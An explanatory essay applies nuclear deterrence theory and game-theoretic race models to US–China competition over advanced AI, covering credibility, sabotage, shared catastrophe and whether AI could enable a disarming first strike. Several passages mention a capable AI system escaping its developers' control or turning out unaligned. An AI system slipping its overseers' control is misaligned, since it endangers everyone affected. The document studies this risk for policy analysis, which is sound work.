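# Deterrence and strategic stability among states competing over advanced AI

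## How deterrence works and why AI raises the question

Deterrence is the effort to keep another state from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Most of the theory dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, when strategists were working out what nuclear weapons had changed. Some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. The United States and China are both building steadily more capable AI systems, and a government that fears its rival's lead might try to stop that rival by threatening sabotage, military attack, or retaliation that would ruin both sides. The same government may also need threats to protect its own AI laboratories. Judging whether such threats can work requires a few ideas first developed for bombers and missiles.

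### Threats, belief and assurance

A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the other side if it acts, as when a nuclear power says it will destroy an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial discourages an opponent by making the action likely to fail. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) explains that denial raises the chance of defeating the aggression, while punishment increases the aggressor's losses. For a data centre, the warehouse of computers on which a company trains its AI, denial might mean stronger walls, better-protected software and a second site.

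Denial costs money up front, but it does not depend on anyone believing a promise about the future, because the defenses are already in place. The strategist Karl Mueller points out, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that poor odds discourage an attacker only if the attempt has some downside. This matters for AI because some ways of attacking an AI project have very little downside. For example, a government whose hackers fail can have them try again the next day.

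Punishment has the opposite problem. It may require few resources until it fails, but it depends entirely on the target believing the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped the field, distinguished between brute force, which a state uses to take what it wants, and the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve. In the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he remarks that the American threat to destroy Soviet society in answer to a surprise attack would do nothing to stop the attack itself. Retaliation would not undo the harm and might bring a further blow, so the target has some reason to doubt that it would come. Strategists call this the problem of credibility, which is the degree to which the target believes that the other side would carry out its threat or promise.

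Whether a threat is believed depends partly on what is at stake. Hardly anyone doubts that a country will fight for its own soil. *Arms and Influence* notes that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking whether it was the right policy. Declaring war over Poland was a different kind of decision, and in such cases it is hard to keep a threat "from sounding like a bluff". Credibility also depends heavily on resolve, meaning how much loss or risk a state will bear before it gives way. Usually only the state itself knows its resolve, and a bluffing government can issue the same statement as a determined one. Threats over AI look closer to the Polish case, because a rival's new AI model kills nobody on the day its training ends, however dangerous it may turn out to be later.

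It also matters whether a threat is meant to prevent something or to undo it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an opponent do something, rather than keep the opponent from starting. He illustrates the difference with two cars. If I park across your road, the decision to collide is yours, and I can wait there indefinitely. If you want to make me move by threatening to ram me, you have to drive so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, since without one the other side can always put off complying. The threat must also specify how far the opponent has to go, because "stop where you are" is clear but "go back" is not.

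The distinction between deterrence and compellence is hard to apply to AI projects, because the ones a rival might object to are already running. A demand not to train a system beyond a certain size is deterrent, while a demand to shut down what has already been built is compellent and harder to enforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. MAIM is deterrence in theory, but it could become compellence once such a bid is under way.

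Both deterrent and compellent threats must come with an assurance that compliance will avert the punishment. In Schelling's account, "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken addition "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. In ordinary deterrence, each day that the opponent stays put and nobody fires more or less confirms the assurance. Assurance is harder with a compellent threat, because a state that demands a retreat of one mile cannot easily show that it will not then demand another. In an AI race, a government that slows its programme under threat needs to believe that the threatened sabotage will not happen anyway and that its rival will not use the pause to pull ahead.

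### Retaliation and stability

Before nuclear weapons, a state that wanted to devastate an enemy's population usually had to beat its army first. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, follows Schelling in treating the end of that requirement as the real nuclear revolution, more important than the size of the explosions. This change lasts only as long as the weapons can survive an attack. A state has second-strike capability when its nuclear forces could still do unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike, for instance because some are on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can escape ruin by striking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction.

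Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons help a weak state deter a strong one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, a country like that without a great-power ally would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power. Today, invading it would be very dangerous even for a much richer country with thousands more warheads, because a few of North Korea's weapons might survive and reach their targets. Fearon doubts that advanced AI could find and destroy those surviving weapons, though others disagree.

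Secure retaliation is also the usual foundation of strategic stability, a condition in which no state sees an advantage in striking first in a crisis or in racing to build arms. Either part of that definition can hold without the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

Crisis stability concerns the temptation to shoot first. Suppose that two states each keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack would destroy them. Both governments know that whoever fires first will do far better than whoever waits. War can then start even if neither wants it, as long as each suspects that the other is about to fire and realises that the other suspects the same. Schelling connects this to assurance, because an enemy who thinks that we are about to attack anyway has a stronger incentive to do what we hoped to deter, and to do it sooner. If both sides can survive an attack and still retaliate,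 even a frightened leader can wait rather than fire first.

Arms-race stability holds when a state expects no lasting gain from building more or better weapons, perhaps because its rivals could match or offset them. Crisis stability does not guarantee it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building for decades even though neither could reliably destroy the other's forces. Fearon expects a similar buildup if AI improves one side's chances of a disarming strike. The other side would hide, disperse and multiply its forces until retaliation was certain again, at considerable expense and with some danger along the way.

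### The simplest calculation

All of this fits into a small piece of arithmetic. Take a state that is considering an act its rival has forbidden. The act could be a dash for dominance in AI, or an attack on the rival's data centres. The state gains G if it acts and nobody punishes it. It loses L if the rival does punish it. Holding back leaves it at zero. If p is the chance of punishment as the state sees it, then acting is worth, on average,

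(1 − p) × G − p × L

and the state holds back when this comes to less than zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives a more general condition: the loss from punishment times its probability must exceed the benefit of the act times the probability of success. The version here assumes that the act succeeds whenever punishment does not follow. If L rises to 990, a 1% chance of punishment is enough to deter. This helps explain why, in the nuclear age, a threat that almost nobody fully believes can still deter if the penalty is severe enough.

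The weak spot is the zero. In a race, a state that holds back may fall behind, and it knows this when it decides. Let X be what it expects holding back to cost. The state now compares acting with a loss of X, and the threshold becomes

p > (G + X) / (G + L).

With X = 30, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The prize and the penalty are unchanged, but the rival's threat has to be four times as believable. To bring the threshold back to 10% through heavier punishment alone, the rival would have to raise L from 90 to 390. If X reaches 90, the threshold is 100%, because even certain punishment would leave the state no worse off than waiting. This is the basic reason fear of falling behind makes deterrence harder.

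Deterrence also weakens when a state isn't assured that compliance will spare it from punishment. Suppose there is no race, but the state sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will punish it even if it complies. Holding back then carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 90 = 18, and the threshold rises from 10% to 28%. A government can therefore make its threats more effective by making punishment for defiance likelier or by making compliance safer, and the second may be easier.

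Denial deters by lowering the chance that the act succeeds. Suppose X is still 30, good defences halve the chance that the act works, and an unpunished failure leaves the state no better off than if it had held back. Acting without punishment then carries an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, an average loss of 10. The threshold falls from 40% to 25%, so a lower probability of punishment is enough to deter the state.

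Nobody can measure G, L or X for a real government, and real governments care about more than average outcomes. The calculation also leaves out why the rival would bother to punish, which is most of the difficulty with credibility. It is still useful for seeing whether each variable makes deterrence more or less likely to work. The variable p is the target's belief, which may have little to do with the rival's actual plans.

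### What AI does to the cost of holding back

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Fearon objects to such descriptions, calling "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder for a definition. The objection is fair, but strategists worry less about the label than about AI's ability to do AI research. AI that is good at this can help build its successor, which may be even better at it. If that loop runs fast, a small lead could become a large one before anybody catches up.

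The most extreme form of this worry is that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance," a state could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be a decisive advantage over nuclear powers.

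In early December 2026, American companies lead and Chinese ones follow some months behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival model's output). AI is also speeding up AI research itself. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the American company Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80%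 of the speed-up to AI assistance.

A three-month lag in AI can matter, even though it is much shorter than the years that separated the first nuclear powers. When AI progress moves twice as fast, 93 days bring as much progress as six months did before, so a lag that stays the same in days can be a growing gap in capability.

The size of X depends on what a government thinks the leader will be able to do. If it sees a 30% chance that holding back would hand its rival a decisive advantage, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100, then X is 30 and the threshold is the 40% worked out above. A government persuaded by Fearon that nuclear weapons will keep protecting their owners, whatever the rival's AI can do, might put the chance at 5%, which would lower X to 5 and the threshold to 15%. The technical argument about AI and nuclear forces therefore affects how convincing a threat has to be.

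Mueller stresses that governments' beliefs will settle the matter before the facts do, and Washington and Beijing may not share the same beliefs. On the American side, Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller thinks that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, copy the results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would hurt itself by wrecking the laboratories it hopes to learn from, so fairly weak threats would deter it, unless Chinese leaders came to believe that whoever wins AI wins.

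## Models of the race: when shared danger restrains and when it does not

The deterrence calculation above treated the loss from holding back as a fixed number, X. In a real race, that loss depends on what the rival does. A state may lose nothing by slowing down if its rival slows down too, but it could lose a great deal if it slows down alone. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, whose results depend on what others choose.

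Unlike most weapons, a very capable AI system could get out of its developers' control, and the damage might reach every country, including their own. That prospect might restrain states even if nobody makes threats. Formal models differ on whether it would.

An early and influential model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined teams that gain speed by skimping on safety. The chance of disaster depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other, and what they know about each other's progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that knowing too much can raise the danger by encouraging teams to skimp further. Later models cover whether a state would choose to race at all.

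### Two states and two speeds

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a deliberately simple model for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline path and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk.

The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers the added danger of misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

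Suppose that the rival stays on the baseline path. Accelerating raises a state's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and it brings on the cost c. The state therefore accelerates when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the value of speed. If the rival is already racing, the state incurs c whatever it does. Matching the rival raises the state's chance of coming first from x back to 0.5. This gain equals the value of speed and comes without adding to c, so racing is always better when the rival races.

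Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. Speed is then worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. One country's average payoffs are as follows, for a small and a larger shared danger:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on the baseline path | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when mutual restraint would have given them 60 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. When c is 30, a country that expects the other to show restraint does better by doing the same, because it gets 60 instead of 50. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because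 a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 if it accelerates too and only 10 if it doesn't.

In this model, mutual racing remains stable however large c becomes. This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country causes all of the added danger and a second makes it no worse, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose instead that one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 30 and two racers lower it by 60. A country whose rival is racing then gets 0 if it joins and 10 if it holds back, so only mutual restraint is stable.

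If the harm from the shared danger is 10 when one side races and 40 when both do, the game becomes chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other does not. The RAND appendix finds chicken only under conditions it calls unrealistic, such as the slower country being more likely to win. But a fairly modest change in the danger is enough to produce chicken, the game most like brinkmanship.

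### How much trust restraint needs

Where restraint and racing are both stable, a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let q be the chance, as the state sees it, that the rival will hold back. Restraint always gives up the value of speed, which is 20 in the example. It saves c only if the rival holds back as well. So restraint is the better choice when

q > value of speed / c.

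A greater shared danger lets two states cooperate with less trust. With c = 30, a state has to be more than two-thirds confident in its rival, while 10% is enough with c = 200.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Other writers call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong, in *Fortune* (2026), apply the stag hunt to AI competition between the United States and China. Their stag includes mutually beneficial commerce and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes.

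Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from the premises of people who want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat other countries' armies would also be very dangerous to its own country if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overturn the country's constitution. A state would have to get past all three dangers to gain anything worthwhile from the race.

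In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the printed table reverses these two numbers). If q is the probability that the other state holds back, a state can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better when q is above 1/9.

In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The required trust is so much higher because the United States fears its own superintelligence much less than China's and counts coming second as the worst possible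 outcome.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that cooperation is achievable, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, describe mutual restraint as the rational choice for each state. In a trust dilemma, however, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, racing is the rational choice.

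How dangerous does AI have to be before the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma? *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, gives a neat answer. Call the value of winning W and the size of the loss from an AI catastrophe D, and let mutual restraint be worth zero. A lone builder then expects to lose by building when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

W / (W + D).

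If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to restrain a state from racing. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. This is the basic deterrence threshold, G / (G + L), where G is the gain from winning and L is the loss, except that the loss comes from an accident instead of a rival's punishment. Because an accident doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry out a threat, the usual doubts about resolve do not arise.

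The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust required. If W = 10, D = 90, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each side has an even chance of winning when both build, a state that assigns a harm of 10 to losing needs to be 44% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the harm is 50, it needs to be 71% confident.

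To show that decision-makers take the danger seriously, the post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put its probability at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control. But company executives do not set national policy, and mentioning a risk in a speech is weak evidence that a leader has estimated it and uses that estimate in decisions.

### When the choice repeats

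Governments continually revise their AI policies, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts for many rounds. Each round has a probability p of ending without AGI, in which case the race continues. Ordinary AI progress gives each country C per round if both stay on the baseline path, and gives F to a country that accelerates alone.

Suppose first that each country picks a speed and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is stable when

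((1 − p) / p) × (value of speed − c) < C − F.

With speed worth 20 and c = 10, a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. When the choice repeats and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable if the careful path pays at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, it must pay at least 10 more. The careful path may not pay more at all, since a country that accelerates may well have better products to sell before AGI arrives.

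Restraint has a better chance if countries can react to each other. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them accelerates, and from then on both race for good. If ordinary AI earnings are the same at either speed, this keeps the peace when

c > (1 − p) × value of speed.

A state that cheats gets a head start only if AGI arrives in that round. But cheating also starts a permanent race, so AGI will eventually arrive by the dangerous route and both states will suffer the loss c. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and a loss of 10. So two states that would race if they chose only once can restrain each other when AGI seems distant.

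The same condition fails once the chance of AGI arriving in the next round goes above 50%. Restraint is therefore weakest when AGI looks close, which is probably when it would be most valuable. If both governments can see that moment coming, restraint fails earlier too. In the last round before it, neither has any future restraint left to protect, so both race, and the same reasoning applies to the round before that. This problem doesn't appear in Abraham and colleagues' model because they keep p fixed, though they suggest letting it change as an extension. The trigger also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

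### A catastrophe that cancels out

A much gloomier result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Here two states are close to deploying AGI. The system is worth V, and deploying it costs I. With probability π it turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. The follower then receives a share S of its value and the leader receives the rest. If the system is not aligned, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. On average the leader gets

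(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the follower gets

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

A state would rather lead than follow when the first amount is larger than the second. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is a race threshold:

V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". However terrible the catastrophe, it does not alter the value at which a state would rather lead than follow. It does alter the value at which leading is worthwhile in itself. The leader breaks even when

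V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π).

Take a race in which the winner gets everything, so that S = 0, with π = 0.8 and I = 10. The race threshold is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5, whatever D is. With D = 100, the break-even value is 30 / 0.8 = 37.5. With D = 1,000, it is 210 / 0.8 = 262.5. Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. As D grows tenfold, the region widens from 25 to 250. (Its width is the break-even value minus the race threshold. The paper's Proposition 3 writes the subtraction the other way round, which would make it shrink.)

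A government's belief that its own system is safer than its rival's can strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. With D = 100, deploying first now has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 100 = 10, because it replaces a riskier launch with a safer one. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It lowers the race threshold from 12.5 to zero. The risk of catastrophe thus affects the decision again, but now as a reason to hurry, and both governments may have this reason if each believes its own system is safer.

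Tan's remedies work on the two payoffs separately. One requires the leader to post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader can lose this money, the loss does not cancel out. Making the leader wait until deployment benefits the two countries combined would take collateral of 2D, since the catastrophe hits both. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help. It is also unclear who would hold the money when the parties are sovereign states.

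The other remedy is to share the prize. With D = 100, raising the follower's share S from zero to 40% lifts the race threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, which closes the suicide region. With D = 1,000, closing it requires a share of nearly 49%. That would be a large concession from a state that had just won, and the follower would need a reason to believe beforehand that the winner would make it.

### Why the two models disagree

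Tan, who thanks two of the RAND authors for their comments, attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will deploy. This matters because the follower's payoff assumes that somebody has deployed, so a comparison between leading and following leaves out the result of both sides waiting.

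That result is easy to restore. With S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 10 as before, a system worth 20 is inside the suicide region for both sizes of catastrophe. If neither state deploys, each gets zero.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | −14 | −194 |
| Follow | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading over following | 6 | 6 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Leading beats following by 6 in both columns, as Tan says. But a state that expects its rival to wait would get −14 or −194 by deploying and zero by waiting, so it would much rather wait. This holds everywhere in the suicide region, because the region covers the cases where the leader expects a loss. A mutual pause would therefore be stable across the same range of values in which Tan's states rush to deploy, and a larger D widens that range.

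The amount of trust a pause needs depends on D as well. Suppose that deploying now guarantees first place, and that q is again the chance that the rival waits. Waiting is better when

q > (π × V − I) / ((1 − π) × D).

The numerator is the advantage of leading and the denominator is the expected catastrophe, so this has the same form as the trust condition for the RAND model. A state needs to be 30% confident that its rival will wait if D = 100, but only 3% confident if D = 1,000. The catastrophe cancels completely only if a state is certain its rival will deploy.

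The same issue affects Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. Tan argues that a state that holds its fire in a nuclear standoff survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. The prize value at which a first strike becomes attractive is then (I + (1 − π) × D) / π, where π is now the chance of disarming the enemy. This threshold rises with D, and steeply if the enemy's forces are secure. With D = 1,000 and a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to be worth 9,100.

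That formula is the same as the break-even formula for AGI with S = 0. In the nuclear case, however, waiting means that nobody strikes, while in the AI case it means that the rival deploys. Tan treats the two differently because a state with second-strike capability gives its rival good reason to wait too, whereas a state that has lost the AGI race, on Tan's assumptions, can no longer punish anybody. The contrast therefore depends on the claim that AGI would make the follower's weapons useless.

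Tan's pessimism has further support, because a pause has to hold every year. If there is a 10% chance each year that the rival breaks it, the chance that it lasts twelve years is 28%, slightly less than the 30% required when D = 100. But a pause also gives safety research more time, and in Tan's model the chance of alignment rises with research time. If eight years of research bring that chance to 80%, another eight bring it to 96%. The break-even value with D = 100 then falls from 37.5 to 14.6, so a system worth 20 becomes worth deploying.

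Tan's pessimistic result does not follow from continuous time alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a continuous race between two firms, each of which can choose any speed from a full pause to a sprint. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour holding back, and the prospect of a future race can discourage a firm from pushing ahead now. However, the paper finds that even very fast safety progress does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Its results for firms are close to those of Abraham and colleagues for states.

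The models predict different responses to a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everybody without destroying them. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or sharing, because D cancels out even when it is larger. In the RAND model, a disaster that convinced both governments that c was 30 rather than 10 would make restraint possible where it had been impossible. A government that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's might still respond by speeding up.

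Tan also points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe, as the cancellation effect would predict. This is weak evidence, since governments that didn't believe the warnings would have done the same.

### Sabotage as a first move

In both of these models, a state can act against its rival only by outpacing it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, allows interference from the start. The United States and China play a series of games, each adding a complication to the one before. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

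Invented growth rates can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose each economy would grow by 4% a year without interference, and sabotage lowers the victim's growth by three percentage points and raises the saboteur's by one. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival grows by 5%, and its rival by 1%. If both sabotage, each grows by 2%. Sabotage adds a point to a country's growth whatever its rival does, so both do it and end up poorer than if neither had.

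This is very different from the deterrence that MAIM is meant to provide. Each side sabotages the other because it benefits from doing so, rather than reserving sabotage as a punishment for crossing a line. For sabotage to deter, states would need a reason to leave alone a rival that has not crossed the line, and in this game they have none.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new arms that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. These make a lead more valuable and falling behind more frightening. Root also adds repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each of the three additions makes competition and instability worse.

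The result for repetition is surprising, because in the model by Abraham and colleagues repetition allows two states in a prisoner's dilemma to restrain each other. One possible explanation is that a grim trigger works only if the victim can still retaliate in the next round. A state that has suffered years of sabotage, or has lost its forces to a wonder weapon or a first strike, may be unable to do so.

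Root finds conditions for cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, only in the final game, where the risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems accumulate as the race goes on. For example, a 2% chance of catastrophe per round adds up to about 33% over twenty rounds. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root concludes that shared danger can make cooperation rational, but only after adding several features that push the other way.

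### What the models leave out

Abraham et al. and Tan both treat the two states as identical, except that Tan lets them disagree about safety. The actual race has a leader and a follower, and the follower may not want to freeze the gap between them. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

With the RAND payoffs still at A = 100, B = 20 and c = 30, a follower could have reason to break an agreement that the leader would keep. In this example, the leader has a 90% chance of coming first if both sides hold back, and the follower could raise its own chance from 10% to 50% by accelerating alone. The follower would gain 0.4 × 80 = 32, slightly more than the 30 it would lose to the danger, so it breaks the agreement. The leader could raise its chance only from 90% to 99%, a gain of about 7, so it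 would hold back. If second place were worth 50, the follower would gain only 20 by accelerating and would hold back as well. A follower with no prospect of catching up would have less reason to cheat, so an agreement to hold back could be easier to maintain when the gap is wide than when it is narrow.

If China could cheaply copy American results, as Mueller suggests it might, second place could even be better than first, making B larger than A. In the RAND model, neither country would then want to race, however small the danger.

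The two states may also disagree about the danger. In the earlier example of identical countries, speed is worth 20 to each. If Washington puts c at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing accelerates whatever Washington does, and Washington accelerates because it expects Beijing to. Convincing only one government that AI is dangerous achieves little in this case. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the two sides need a shared assessment of the risk and ways to verify each other's restraint.

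Tan expects the cancellation effect to survive in a race among many states, because the catastrophe would still appear in every state's payoff. But trust is harder to establish with more players, because a pause depends on all of the others holding back. If a government is 90% sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 59% sure that all five will. Some of those rivals may be companies, whose gains and losses differ from those of the states they operate in.

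Finally, in the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues, states cannot negotiate, signal how determined they are, or attack. A government that expects to lose the race can only speed up or accept second place. Real governments can do all three, and one that sees its position slipping may decide to use force while it still can.

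## Whether advanced AI could remove the power to retaliate

Tan's model assumes that a state that loses the race to AGI can no longer punish the winner. Between nuclear powers, that would be true only if the winner could escape nuclear retaliation. To do so, it would have to find the loser's submarines and mobile launchers (trucks that carry missiles) and destroy them almost at once, along with the missiles in underground silos. It would also want to disable the command systems that pass on the order to fire, and to shoot down any missiles the loser still managed to launch. Strategists call an attack that leaves the enemy with no usable nuclear weapons a splendid first strike.

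### How good the strike has to be

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and an attack has the same independent chance, s, of destroying each one. On average, 100 × (1 − s) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is s¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
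| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The success rate an attacker needs from this table depends on the stakes. In the earlier deterrence calculation, a state that stood to gain 10 and lose 90 held back if the chance of punishment was above 10%. It would therefore need a success rate of about 99.9% against each launcher before attacking. If it stood to lose 990, it would need 99.99%.

Firing two warheads at each target may not help much. If the 95% reflects warheads that sometimes malfunction, a second one raises the chance of destroying each launcher to 99.75%, and the chance that none survives to 78%. But if the attacker doesn't know where 5% of the launchers are, the second warhead will miss them too.

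Missile defence helps the attacker more, because it can stop warheads from launchers that survive the strike. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defences stop 90% of them. A 95% strike then has a 61% chance of avoiding any retaliation, compared with 0.6% without defences. If the defences stop 98%, the chance rises to 90%. The combination can therefore work even if neither the strike nor the defences are nearly perfect. Submarines are the exception, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads, and defences that stopped 98% of those would still let four through.

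These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but one event could affect them all. If an attack on command systems has a 50% chance of preventing every surviving launcher from firing, a strike with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher escapes retaliation slightly more than half the time. Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If a single mistake, such as a decoy that fools every sensor, has a 20% chance of spoiling the whole operation, the 99.9% strike succeeds only 72% of the time. The average number of survivors can therefore be misleading. An attack with a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and a 5% chance of destroying none leaves five on average, the same as the independent 95% strike, but it is about 160 times as likely to destroy them all.

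Some strategists would not consider a first strike a failure just because one launcher survived. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, described the disagreement in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said most academics think destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy, he said, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view might value AI even if it fell well short of making a splendid first strike possible.

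### Finding what is hidden

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also becoming quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy notes in the interview that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide.

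AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals, such as faint sounds, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives one of the most concrete accounts of how this might work. Large numbers of radar satellites would look for wakes through cloud and darkness, and other satellites would scan the water with lasers, which could reveal even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites found.

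Each part of this plan has weaknesses. Wakes are visible only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own navies could attack the drones. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

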